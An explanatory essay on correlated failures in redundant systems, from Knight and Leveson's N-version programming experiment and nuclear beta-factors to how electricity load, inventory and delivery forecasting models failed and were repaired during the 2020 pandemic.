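The best-known test of independence is an experiment that Knight and Leveson reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen.

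Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each was given a different set so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests.

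At least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The published test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Their statistic was 100.5, against a threshold of 2.33, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

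Contact between students is unlikely to explain the joint failures, because many involved programs from both universities. In a million tests, one program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If they had failed independently, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

Some of the shared faults were mistakes about the problem itself. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give a wrong answer when the computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several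 faults in common with other programs.

The experiment was limited because most of the programmers had worked professionally for less than a year and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would hold for other applications. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

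The same data also support redundancy. Littlewood and colleagues note that Knight and Leveson examined every possible group of three programs, with each group deciding by majority vote. On average, the groups were about ten times as reliable as a single program, but some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

### The beta-factor in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers face the same question about emergency pumps and other back-up equipment. They often answer it with a single number, the beta-factor (β), which is the probability that when one unit fails, the others fail too because of a common cause. If each unit fails with probability *p*, the chance that two fail together is roughly

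β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

The first term is the chance that a common cause makes both units fail, and the second is the chance that they fail separately. When *p* is small, the first term is usually much larger, so a modest β can remove most of the expected benefit of a second unit.

Littlewood cites a study of redundant hardware by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues (1981), who said that some data existed for β values between 0.07 and 0.4. Their example is a system of three units that works if at least two of them work, and that must not fail more than once in 1,000 demands. If the units failed independently, each could fail on up to 1.8% of demands. With a realistic allowance for common causes, the limit for each unit falls below 0.5%.

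A single β cannot match the forecasting example for both two models and five. A β of about 0.23 reproduces how often two models fail together, but for five models it predicts a joint failure once in 158 days, about twice as often as in the example. This happens because the beta-factor model assumes that a common cause always stops every unit, while each model in the example has a 20% chance of getting an extreme day right.

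A more serious difficulty is that β can change as the units improve. Littlewood raises the possibility that engineers remove the faults peculiar to each unit and leave the shared ones in place. Suppose the forecasting teams cut their failure rate on ordinary days from 2% to 0.5% and make no progress on extreme days. The average failure rate falls by more than half, from 2.78% to 1.30%, but the chance that two models fail together falls only from 0.68% to 0.64%. The probability that a second model fails, given that the first has failed, rises from 24% to 50%.

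Before estimating β, analysts have to decide which components to group together. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes these groups as components with a high potential for common-cause failure, usually because they are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For forecasters, a similar list would include shared weather vendors and software suppliers, which contribute to algorithmic monoculture.

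### How far the comparison with software holds

A program that fails on a given input will keep failing on it until somebody repairs the program, but an operator can correct its forecast during an event. In the earlier example, the model that relied partly on yesterday's load would have failed by the 5% rule on the first cold day and recovered on the second. The value of θ that matters to a grid operator is therefore the one at the time it has to order slow plants to start.

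Correcting models can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the software models to programs that engineers debug over time, and describes a trade-off in which debugging makes programs more reliable but may make them less diverse. Forecasting models could lose diversity in a similar way if forecasters all refit them to the same few unusual days. The model in the example over-forecast when the cold ended, so if many operators had made the same correction, their errors would have coincided again, this time in the opposite direction.

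Still, the main result does not depend on fixed faults. Littlewood describes the engineer R. P. Hughes's model of identical pumps, in which each pump fails at random with a probability that depends on how stressful the conditions are. This model leads to the same equation, with stressful conditions in place of hard inputs. A forecasting team that sometimes catches its error and sometimes misses it is more like one of these pumps than like a program with fixed faults.

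Forecast errors also vary in size, and a threshold throws that information away. If five operators each forecast 4% too little, none of them has failed by the 5% rule, although together they could be short of a great deal of power. A version of the argument without a threshold replaces θ(*x*) with *b*(*x*), the average error on day *x* of all the models that might have been built. If the models' remaining errors are independent on any given day, the correlation between two of them is

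ρ = Var(*b*) / σ²,

where σ² is the variance of one model's error over all days. This equation gives the 0.07 in the averaging example. It also keeps the sign of the error.

Another difference is that N-version programs all receive the same input, while grid operators forecast different areas with different weather. Littlewood and Miller's equation can account for this if A and B are two areas instead of two methods. The covariance is high when a cold front covers both areas on the same day. It is lower when the front takes two days to cross from one to the other, and could be negative if one area is recovering as the other freezes. Whether forecasts fail together therefore depends on the size and speed of the weather system as well as on the models.

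The assumption that models fail independently on a given day is the one least likely to hold for forecasters. If two operators use the same weather forecast and it is three degrees too warm, their models can fail together on a day that most other models would have handled well. Eckhardt and Lee's formula would then underestimate the probability of joint failure, because it covers only the joint failures that remain when teams work separately, and any shared component adds to those.

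The size of the effect has to be measured, because 0.02, 0.8 and 1% are invented numbers, but rare failures are hard to study by experiment. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable. Forecasting failures are easier to study, since many operators forecast the same storm and record the results. If 30 out of 40 comparable operators missed by more than 5%, an estimate of θ for that storm would be 0.75. But 40 forecasts of one storm provide only one value of θ, and estimating Var(θ) requires many storms.

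## Electricity forecasts in the 2020 lockdowns

The lockdowns of spring 2020 caused a relation shift on many grids within a few weeks, meaning that the same inputs led to a different outcome. Offices, shops and factories closed while the weather and the calendar stayed within their usual ranges. Power plants and lines stayed intact, so the forecast errors are easier to separate from other faults than in a winter storm.

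### How far load fell

Researchers estimate what load would have been without the lockdowns using a model fitted to earlier data, and treat the amount by which the model over-forecasts as an estimate of the lockdowns' effect. Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, did this for seven US grid operators. On average, daily peak load was 2.1% below the estimate in March, 8.1% in April, 7.9% in May and 3.0% in June. The April shortfall ranged from 3.4% in Texas to 10.2% in New York and the Midwest. The Texas figure is uncertain, with a 50% interval of 1.8% to 6.7%.

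Electricity demand fell much more in some parts of Europe. *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021) estimates a drop of about 35% in northern Italy. Earlier analyses put the drop above 40%, but they compared 2020 with past years without allowing for the weather. Italy's first restrictions, on 23 February, had no visible effect on load, while those of 9 March had the strongest effect, mainly on working days. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) puts the lockdown's effect at 5,600 MW in France and 3,300 MW in Germany.

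The daily pattern of electricity demand changed as well. *Power and the Pandemic* (2020) found that in some countries, load on working days in April 2020 resembled weekend load in earlier years. Morning peaks moved to late morning in France, Germany and Spain, and to the evening in Italy and the United Kingdom. A forecast with the right daily total could therefore still be wrong for most hours.

### The direction of the errors

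The same study provides the broadest evidence on whether forecasts were too high or too low. It compared week-ahead forecasts with actual demand in 27 European countries and California and found many over-forecasts, which took about three to five weeks to correct. This does not show that all the forecasts were too high, and operators rely more on day-ahead forecasts, which use fresher data.

Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, looked at published day-ahead forecasts on randomly selected days in April 2019 and April 2020. California's over-forecast grew from 1.28% to 5.39%. Germany's error changed sign, from −3.51% to +2.49%, but was smaller in magnitude in 2020, although the study describes the 2020 errors as significantly larger.

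The selected German days may not be typical. According to *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (2023), errors in German day-ahead load forecasts averaged 1.56% of load from 2016 to 2019. Daytime forecasts tended to be too low, so over-forecasting in April 2020 would still have reversed the usual pattern.

The Californian result is less certain. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) found that the state's mean error was considerably smaller in 2020 than in 2019, which was an unusually bad year. It also found larger errors in Florida and New York in the four weeks after their stay-at-home orders.

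The size of the errors also varied from grid to grid. In northern Italy, forecast errors by Terna, the national grid operator, were roughly four times their normal size. In most US markets, *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) found larger day-ahead errors before May and better accuracy soon after. By July, forecasts seemed more accurate than a year earlier, and the study concluded that the errors had stayed within a tolerable range. The evidence that errors on different grids ran in the same direction is good, though not uniform, while the evidence for very large errors comes from only some grids.

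### Why over-forecasting did not cause blackouts

An operator that over-forecasts load starts too many plants, but it can usually correct this by turning them down. If it expects 52,500 MW and load turns out to be 50,000 MW, it has to lower the plants' output by about 5%. If it expects 47,500 MW instead, it has to find another 2,500 MW or shed load.

However, most thermal plants cannot be turned down below a minimum output, and if supply still exceeds load, the grid's frequency rises. Lightly loaded lines also push voltage up. Heavy spinning generators slow any change in frequency, an effect called inertia. The grid has less inertia when load is low, because wind and solar farms, which provide little of it, supply a larger share of the power.

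Great Britain had all these problems in 2020. *Ancillary services in Great Britain during the COVID-19 lockdown* (2021) explains that low load and high renewable output left little room for gas and coal plants, which provide inertia. The grid operator, National Grid ESO, expected large nuclear units to keep running at high output, which would have left even less room. On the night of 28 June, national demand fell to 13,400 MW, the lowest on record at the time. National Grid ESO's article *How lockdown is affecting the costs of managing the electricity system* lists voltage, inertia and frequency as the properties that cost money to manage when demand is low.

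Balancing the British electricity system cost £718 million from March to July 2020, about £200 million (39%) more than the operator, National Grid ESO, had expected, according to the energy regulator Ofgem's *Open letter on our review of spring and summer 2020* (2020). S&P Global (2020) reported that the operator had contracted the Sizewell B nuclear plant to halve its output. The power company Drax estimated that this contract cost more than £50 million and that turning down wind farms cost around £20 million a month. National Grid ESO also set up a paid turn-down service and signed contracts that let it run power stations at a lower minimum output. A review that National Grid ESO published found the Sizewell contract justified because nobody could be sure how much reduction the alternatives would deliver.

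Better day-ahead forecasts would have saved little of this money. An operator who perfectly forecasts demand of 13,400 MW still has to run a very lightly loaded grid. The £200 million gap reflects a wrong planning assumption about the whole season more than a model's daily error.

The same caution applies to Italy, where operators spent more on re-dispatch (changing plant schedules after the market has set them). *(Machine) Learning from the COVID-19 Lockdown about Electricity Market Performance* (2022) estimates that the lockdown raised these costs by 37%, or €129 million over seven weeks. It compares the fall in demand to a doubling of Italy's renewable output, since both leave conventional plants with less demand to meet.

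Low demand may also have disturbed prices. In Chicago, Ruan and colleagues counted about 35 extreme prices a week from March to June 2020, up from about 7 a week one year earlier, and the extreme prices were often low. Natural gas prices fell sharply in the same months, but the researchers still found a link between the pandemic and abnormal electricity prices in Boston after controlling for gas prices.

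The lockdowns therefore support the premise that many operators can err in the same direction, but they hardly test whether each operator's back-up depends on the others' forecasts being right. An operator with too much power does not need to import any, and if its neighbours also have a surplus and exporting becomes harder, it can still turn down its own plants. An equally large and sudden rise in load would have been a much harder test.

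### Updating the French model day by day

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested several corrections to a generalised additive model, the type that EDF, the main French electricity provider, uses as its lead forecasting tool. The model adds up separate curves for temperature, time of year and other inputs, plus terms for the load one day and one week earlier. The researchers trained a separate model for each half-hour of the day on data from 2012 to August 2019.

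All the models tended to over-forecast at the start of the lockdown. The original model kept over-forecasting even though it used recent load as an input, and its average error rose from 1.39% to 4.83% in the first month. At EDF, experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

One repair keeps the shape of each curve but multiplies it by a coefficient that can change over time. A Kalman filter updates the coefficients after each day's actual load arrives:

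new coefficient = old coefficient + gain × (actual load − forecast).

The gain is high when the old coefficient is uncertain and low when load is noisy. After years of steady data, the estimated uncertainty in the coefficients is very small, so even a large forecast error hardly changes them.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a single coefficient scales a usual load of 60,000 MW, and a lockdown cuts the load to 54,000 MW. Random noise in the load has a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. If the uncertainty in the coefficient amounts to only 300 MW of load, the filter corrects

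300² / (300² + 1,000²) = 8%

of the miss. The next forecast is 59,505 MW, which is still 10.2% too high. If the forecaster raises the uncertainty to 6,000 MW on the day the lockdown begins, the filter corrects 97% of the miss, and the next forecast is 54,162 MW, only 0.3% too high.

Obst and colleagues raised the uncertainty in this way at the start of the French lockdown. They call this increase a break, and they compared filters with and without one.

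| Method | Before lockdown | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, constant coefficients, no break | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, drifting coefficients, no break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, drifting coefficients, break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Weighted combination | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
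| Weighted combination with Saturday model | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The filter that assumed constant coefficients and had no break was almost useless in the first month. The break worked because a person knew when the lockdown began and gave the model that date. A forecaster could not do this for a shift in the relationship that started without an announcement.

Lockdown dates help less when forecasts are made further ahead. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* added an indicator for lockdown weeks, using dates known only in hindsight. This lowered the average error for France, but another model in the study still did better, and the researchers found the sudden fall in load hard to capture.

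Fine-tuning starts from the old model's coefficients and takes a limited number of small steps towards the values that best fit the new data. Stopping early prevents a few unusual days from overwriting what the model learned from years of data. In the French model, fine-tuning mostly changed the terms for recent load. The old model had learned that load rises sharply from Sunday to Monday, but in the lockdown every day resembled a Saturday. Fine-tuning therefore lowered the weight of Sunday's load in the Monday forecast and raised the weight of Friday's load in the Saturday forecast.

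The researchers also combined the models, giving more weight to those that had recently improved the combined forecast. One of the models treated every day as a Saturday. On its own it had an error of 6.09% in the first month, but adding it to the combination cut the combined error from 3.01% to 2.54%. It helped because it under-forecast while the other models over-forecast, so its errors partly offset theirs.

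The best methods roughly halved the first month's error, but it was still about twice the pre-lockdown level. From mid-April, their accuracy was close to normal. A real operator would probably have done somewhat worse, because the test used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts and gave each half-hourly model the load from exactly 24 hours earlier, which day-ahead forecasters often lack.

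### Weekends and phone data

Another way to make up for missing lockdown data is to train on ordinary days that resemble a lockdown. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, trained neural networks for New York only on weekends before the stay-at-home order. Over the ten weeks after the order, a recurrent network trained on all earlier days had an average error of 5.32%, up from 3.22% before. Training only on weekends lowered this to 3.85%. Two other networks improved by less, from 4.48% to 4.04% and from 4.85% to 4.13%. An operator can use this method from the first day of a lockdown, but the poor results of the French Saturday model suggest that it will not work everywhere.

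A modeller can also add an input that records what people are doing. Chen and colleagues used data from Google and Apple on visits to shops and workplaces and on requests for directions. Such data turn part of the relation shift into an input shift. They compared four neural networks for each of 12 regions in the first half of May 2020:

- The original network used data from 2018 and 2019.
- The retrained network used data from 15 February to 30 April 2020, about 11 weeks.
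- The mobility network used the same 11 weeks and the phone data.
- The pooled network also learned from several regions at once.

| Region | Original | Retrained | Mobility | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 15.01% | 7.55% | 6.51% | 2.28% |
| Boston | 6.55% | 15.26% | 4.38% | 2.91% |
| New York state | 12.91% | 15.55% | 6.25% | 5.24% |
| Germany | 7.73% | 7.77% | 6.24% | 4.52% |
| France | 22.71% | 8.31% | 5.93% | 4.10% |
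| Average of all 12 | 11.38% | 11.31% | 5.41% | 3.14% |

Retraining increased the error in 7 of the 12 regions. Eleven weeks of data is little for a large network, and behaviour kept changing as restrictions eased. Both the original and retrained networks consistently over-forecast. Using the phone data halved the average error and centred the errors more closely on zero.

The original networks are a weak baseline, though. The French network had an error of 22.71%, while Obst and colleagues' unrepaired model averaged 3.12% over a period that includes the same two weeks. Comparing the retrained and mobility networks is more informative, because both used the same weeks of data.

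Ruan and colleagues used phone data more simply in New York City. They left the old model unchanged and used the previous day's mobility in a linear correction fitted to the model's recent errors. A neural network's average error had risen from 3.10% to 8.63%, and the correction lowered it to 5.25%. Updating the network on new observations instead gave an error of 8.73%. Fine-tuning may have worked better in France because the French researchers kept updating their model throughout the lockdown. The New York forecasts started on 21 March, a day before the stay-at-home order, so an update made then would have used data from few lockdown days.

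Wang and Wang had less success with mobility data. Their recurrent network's error fell only from 5.32% to 5.21% with this input, and their other two networks did worse with it than with no repair. The mobility data did not cover the years before 2020, so they had to fill those years with zeros, which may have made the input misleading. When new data cover only a few weeks, a small correction to an existing model could be safer than adding a new input to a large network.

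### Deep networks in Portugal and Melbourne

Models that forecast well in ordinary years did not always do so in the lockdown. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues, 2023) compared three deep networks' day-ahead forecasts of Portuguese electricity load. On 2019 data, N-BEATS, a deep stack of fully connected layers, had an average error of 2.00%, compared with 2.09% for a recurrent network and 2.24% for a temporal convolutional network.

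They then trained the same designs on data up to 2018, tuned them on 2019 and tested them on 2020. Errors rose in spring and summer, especially for N-BEATS and the recurrent network in spring. The convolutional network, the least accurate of the three in 2019, lost much less accuracy. The researchers suggest that it had fitted the old patterns less closely, so the change in those patterns affected it less. This is plausible, but they tested one version of each design in one country, and none of the networks used weather data. In the Texan tests on 2024 and 2025, by contrast, the ranking of the networks stayed the same on extreme days.

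The Portuguese networks received the latest 7 or 10 days of load as an input, but the researchers did not refit them during 2020. In *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how refitting affected forecasts for 13 groups of buildings in Melbourne. After three months of initial training, they either froze each model or updated it with every new hourly reading. They also tested FSNet, a continual-learning network, which is updated on new data while preserving what it learned from old data. Simple updating can erase earlier patterns.

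In one group of buildings with an average load of 160 kWh an hour, the frozen version of N-BEATS had an average error of 11.7 kWh before the first lockdown and 76.2 kWh during it. With hourly updates, the error rose only from 7.0 to 16.4 kWh. FSNet had even lower errors, 5.3 and 11.8 kWh, and was the best method in 12 of the 13 groups. Mobility data from pedestrian counters helped in only five groups.

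Some of this advantage comes from the design of the test. Few operators would freeze a model after three months of training, and hourly updates give a model much fresher data than a day-ahead forecaster has. The frozen model's error was higher between the two lockdowns (92.9 kWh) than during either of them, so the lockdowns alone may not explain the change in load. Still, the relation shift looked much less serious when models were updated. In nine groups, the best method's error was largest before the first lockdown, partly because load varied less once the buildings emptied.

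### Learning from places that locked down first

All the methods that update on local data have the same weakness on the first day, when there are no local data. Italy's national lockdown began on 9 March, a week before French behaviour changed, and Obst and colleagues used this head start. They fitted a model to Italian load from 2015 to 2019 and fine-tuned it on 28 February to 15 March 2020. They then transferred the change in its coefficients to the French model:

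new French coefficients = old French coefficients + ρ × change in Italian coefficients.

Here ρ is the ratio of French to Italian load. On the first two days of the French lockdown, the root mean square error was 3,005 MW for the original model, 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with a break, and 1,984 MW for the Italian transfer, about a third less than for the original model.

The transferred model lost its advantage as Italian load recovered faster than French load. From mid-April, its average error was 6.09%, about twice that of the model with no repair. Fine-tuning it on French data reduced the error to 1.72%. Over the first month, however, this combined method was no more accurate than fine-tuning on French data alone, so the Italian data helped mainly in the first days.

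Chen and colleagues extended this idea by pooling data across regions. Regions of similar size shared the first three layers of a five-layer network, and each had its own final layers. The regions were at different stages of closing and reopening, so their combined data was more varied than any single region's. Pooling cut the average error from 5.41% to 3.14%, but the shared layers could also make the regional models' errors more alike in a later shock.

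The staggered timing of the lockdowns therefore made shared errors less likely to cause joint failure. If France and Italy had closed on the same day, French forecasters would have had no Italian lockdown to learn from. The French forecasters also had a week to collect the data and refit their model, much longer than operators have when a cold front crosses their region in a day or two.

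## Stock, delivery and navigation models in the pandemic

The lockdowns reduced demand for electricity but increased demand for many groceries and for home delivery. A retailer that underestimates demand runs short of goods, and the supplier it turns to often also serves its rivals. Retail was therefore a better test than electricity of whether back-ups fail when many forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

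### A reorder rule as a control loop

A supermarket's reorder rule, which orders enough to bring stock up to a target, is a control loop. Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, write the target as

target = forecast sales over the lead time + *z* × σ.

The lead time is the wait between placing an order and receiving it. The second term is the safety stock, where σ is the estimated standard deviation of the forecast errors over the lead time. The retailer chooses *z* according to how often it is willing to run out. Each order is then

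order = last period's sales + change in the target.

If the stock target stays fixed, the retailer orders exactly what it sold. But most retailers update their forecasts after every period, so a surge in sales can increase the order in three ways. The retailer replaces the goods it sold, raises its forecast for the whole lead time, and adds safety stock because the surge was itself a forecast error.

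Orders to the supplier therefore swing more than sales to customers, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the term after noticing that retailers' orders for nappies varied widely even though babies used them at a fairly constant rate.

Chen and colleagues calculated the size of the effect for a retailer that forecasts with the average of its last *p* periods of sales. If sales vary at random around a constant level and the lead time is *L* periods, the variance of orders is at least

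1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

times the variance of sales. With a lead time of two months, this is 1.4 for a 12-month average, 2.5 for a four-month average and 5 for a two-month average. Using only recent data helps a forecaster catch up with a relation shift, as it did for French electricity, but here it makes orders more erratic.

A retailer's orders can vary more than its sales even when it makes no mistake. In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) analysed a retailer that minimises its costs and knows that part of any surge in demand will last into the next period. If half of it lasts, their formula puts the variance of orders at 1.75 times that of sales when delivery is immediate, and 2.8 times when delivery takes three periods. Sterman (1989) had earlier attributed the bullwhip effect to players' misjudgements in an experimental supply-chain game.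 Lee and colleagues accept that misjudgement contributes but argue that rational ordering could also produce the effect. If they are right, better forecasters alone would not remove it.

### Three retailers and one supplier

The numbers in this example are invented. Three retailers each sell 1,000 packs of toilet paper a month and buy from the same supplier. Each retailer's sales rise 40% to 1,400 in March, then return to 1,000 a month from April.

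Retailer A's forecasting model predicts that last month's sales will repeat, Retailer B's averages the last two months, and Retailer C's averages the last four. Each retailer sets its stock target at two months of forecast sales plus a safety stock. After the March surge, each adds 200 packs to its safety stock, then removes them a month later, when sales are back to normal.

At the start of April, Retailer B orders 2,000 packs, twice as many as usual. Of these, 1,400 replace the packs it sold in March. Its forecast has risen from 1,000 to 1,200 packs a month, which adds 400 to its two-month stock target, and the extra safety stock adds another 200.

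| Month | Customers buy | A orders | B orders | C orders | Supplier receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| April | 3,000 | 2,400 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 6,200 |
| May | 3,000 | 0 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| June | 3,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| July | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| August | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 2,800 |

The supplier's orders more than double in April, when customers are already buying the normal amount, then fall to about half their usual level in May. If the retailers' targets covered four months of sales instead of two, the April orders would reach 7,600.

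The swings grow further up the chain. Suppose the supplier orders from a paper mill using Retailer B's rule, but without a safety stock. It orders 9,400 packs in May and 200 in June, although customers never bought more than 4,200 packs in a month. Lee and colleagues use the term "double forecasting" for this repeated processing of the same signal. They recommend that retailers share their sales and stock data so the supplier can see what customers are buying.

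### What synchrony adds

A retailer acting alone would produce the same bullwhip effect in its own orders. But when several retailers' orders surge together, the supplier can't offset one retailer's high orders with another's low ones.

Sucky (2009), in *The bullwhip effect in supply chains*, argues that models with one retailer and one supplier overestimate the bullwhip effect because real suppliers serve many customers, whose orders partly cancel out unless they are perfectly correlated. The same calculation applies to neighbouring grids that share reserve.

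In the example, suppose the surge reaches Retailer A in March, Retailer B in April and Retailer C in May. Each retailer's orders rise and fall exactly as before, only later. The supplier now receives orders for 4,400 packs in its busiest month instead of 6,200, and for 2,400 in its quietest month instead of 1,600.

The timing of the surges can determine whether there is a shortage. If the supplier can ship 4,500 packs a month, it can meet every order when the surges are staggered but has to ration when they coincide. If it rations in proportion to order size, Retailer B orders 2,000 packs and receives 1,452.

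Rationing also gives the retailers a reason to order more than they need. Retailer B could get its 2,000 packs by ordering 3,360 if the others did not change their orders. But the others have the same incentive, so all three may inflate their orders without getting any more goods. Lee and colleagues call this the rationing game and treat it as a separate cause of the bullwhip effect. A manager can inflate orders this way without any forecasting model, so a huge order during a shortage is weak evidence that a model failed.

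Retail demand for toilet paper rose by more than 700% early in the 2020 pandemic, according to Supply Chain Digest, although people used little more than before. The trade publication was summarising a newspaper column, so the figure is better evidence that buying outpaced use than of the exact size of the rise. A model that treated a surge like this as lasting demand would have ordered stock that customers already had at home.

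### Stock models in spring 2020

Many of the early accounts of models failing came from firms that sell analytics or advice. *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models* (JL, 2020) reposts an article by Will Heaven from *MIT Technology Review*. In it, an executive at the AI consultancy Pactera Edge describes how bulk orders disrupted the automated inventory system of a company that supplies sauces and condiments to Indian retailers. The system had never been trained on such a spike. The consultancy said that "automation is in tailspin", but the article gives no error figures for the condiment company and reports that other firms' systems were still working with occasional manual corrections.

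The same article has better evidence that the shock was widespread. Nozzle, a consultancy for Amazon sellers, tracked the ten most common search terms on Amazon in several countries. Searches for pandemic products filled these lists in less than a week at the end of February. Interest peaked first in Italy, then in Spain, France, Canada and the United States, with Britain and Germany slightly behind. Retailers in different countries therefore faced similar surges within a short period, although their forecasts may not have been equally wrong.

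Some models trained on ordinary behaviour fared better. Featurespace, which sells software for detecting card fraud, reported little disruption because people mostly kept some of their old spending habits and dropped others. Its engineers did have to adjust for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. Featurespace had a commercial interest in saying that its product worked, as Pactera Edge did in saying that companies needed help.

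The Verge's *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don’t work* describes a case close to the invented example. A product's sales at a large retailer rose by 40% in March 2020, and the retailer placed a huge order for April. The manufacturer knew that demand had already fallen back and told the retailer, which reduced the order. Joel Beal, co-founder of the analytics company Alloy, told this story without naming either firm and said he was seeing the same thing "over and over". This is one vendor's anecdote, but the mechanism is specific and plausible. It also shows how a supplier with sales data can stop the bullwhip effect by phoning the retailer.

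*Data Science, Quarantined*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports similar accounts from interviews with directors of data science and analytics at several companies. One manager joked that the automated models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well". As demand changed, companies stopped relying on their machine-learning demand forecasts and used moving averages or the previous day's shipments instead.

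Many companies left their automated models running to study how the models performed. At the clothing manufacturer Hanesbrands, which used more than 100,000 models to forecast demand, staff began checking reports of unusual results at least weekly instead of monthly. A consumer goods company turned to models it had built for hurricanes.

These interviews are more reliable evidence of model failures than the vendors' accounts, because the managers had less to gain from reporting them. But they include no error rates, and there are too few of them to show how common the failures were. They are also evidence against the fourth premise, that operators act before anyone corrects the error, because the managers noticed the problem and overrode the models.

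Overriding a model does not necessarily make orders steadier. Forecasting from yesterday's shipments alone is equivalent to using a moving average with a one-day window, which gives the most erratic orders under Chen and colleagues' formula. If many companies had ordered automatically this way, abandoning their separate models could have made their orders more alike. Managers who used the recent figures only to understand what was happening would have avoided this.

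### Finding groceries at Instacart

Instacart is an American company whose shoppers collect groceries from other companies' stores. A learned model estimates the chance that each item is on the shelf, and the app uses that estimate to decide whether to offer the item. Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the accuracy of a measure the company used to track found items fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March, and recovered to about 85% by June.

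Instacart trained the model mainly on shoppers' reports of whether they had found an item. It cut the training data from several weeks of reports to no more than ten days, and updated the estimates every hour instead of every three hours. Sharath Rao, its machine learning director, described this as a compromise between more data and fresher data.

The fall from 93% to 61% is large, but it does not measure the model's error alone, because stores were also running out of goods. Even a perfect model could only hide missing items from customers, not restock them. The article does not explain how Instacart calculated the measure, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from shortages and how much from bad estimates.

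In a later account of the pandemic, Instacart confirmed that its model had struggled to keep up with changing stocks and that cancellations due to missing items had spiked. It also described a remedy that did not require retraining. The app offers an item only if its estimated chance of being in stock is above a threshold, and staff can raise the threshold while the model catches up.

Suppose the app normally shows an item only if the model estimates at least a 70% chance that it is in stock, and in a crisis those estimates are 20 percentage points too high. Raising the threshold to 90% corrects for the error. But if only the estimates for rice are too high, raising the threshold for everything would also hide shampoo that is probably on the shelf. Instacart therefore set different thresholds for different retailers, places and types of product. This works only while the model still ranks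 items roughly correctly, because if every item had the same estimate, no threshold could separate those in stock from those that had sold out.

### Retraining at DoorDash

DoorDash, an American restaurant-delivery company, reached the opposite conclusion about old data. *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020) describes how the company forecasts orders for each region and half-hour to decide how many drivers it needs. The model uses boosted trees, with inputs such as recent demand and whether the day is a holiday. It had learned from earlier years that people eat out more from March to May. When restaurants closed their dining rooms, the model severely under-forecast orders, but its performance later recovered without retraining.

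Too few drivers mean late meals, and too many mean that drivers earn less, so DoorDash penalizes under-forecasts and over-forecasts of orders differently. With invented penalties of 0.25 per order for an over-forecast and 0.75 for an under-forecast, forecasting 20 orders too many gives a penalty of 5, and forecasting 20 too few gives 15. The model then learns to forecast somewhat high. Each day, the company checks what share of its orders fell in regions and half-hours with an over-forecast, and it tries to keep that share within a target range.

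In a three-week test, the retrained model kept the balance between over-forecasts and under-forecasts within the range 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the old model. The variance of its results was 2.8%, down from 7.9%. These figures do not give the average size of the errors. Cai and the team had also changed the model's settings and inputs, and they ran the test after the first shock. The test is therefore evidence that a company can repair such a model, but it does not measure how badly the old one failed in March.

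Giving less weight to data from before the pandemic, or from its chaotic first weeks, made little difference or made the forecasts worse. Training on a full year of data instead of the last eight weeks improved the model significantly.

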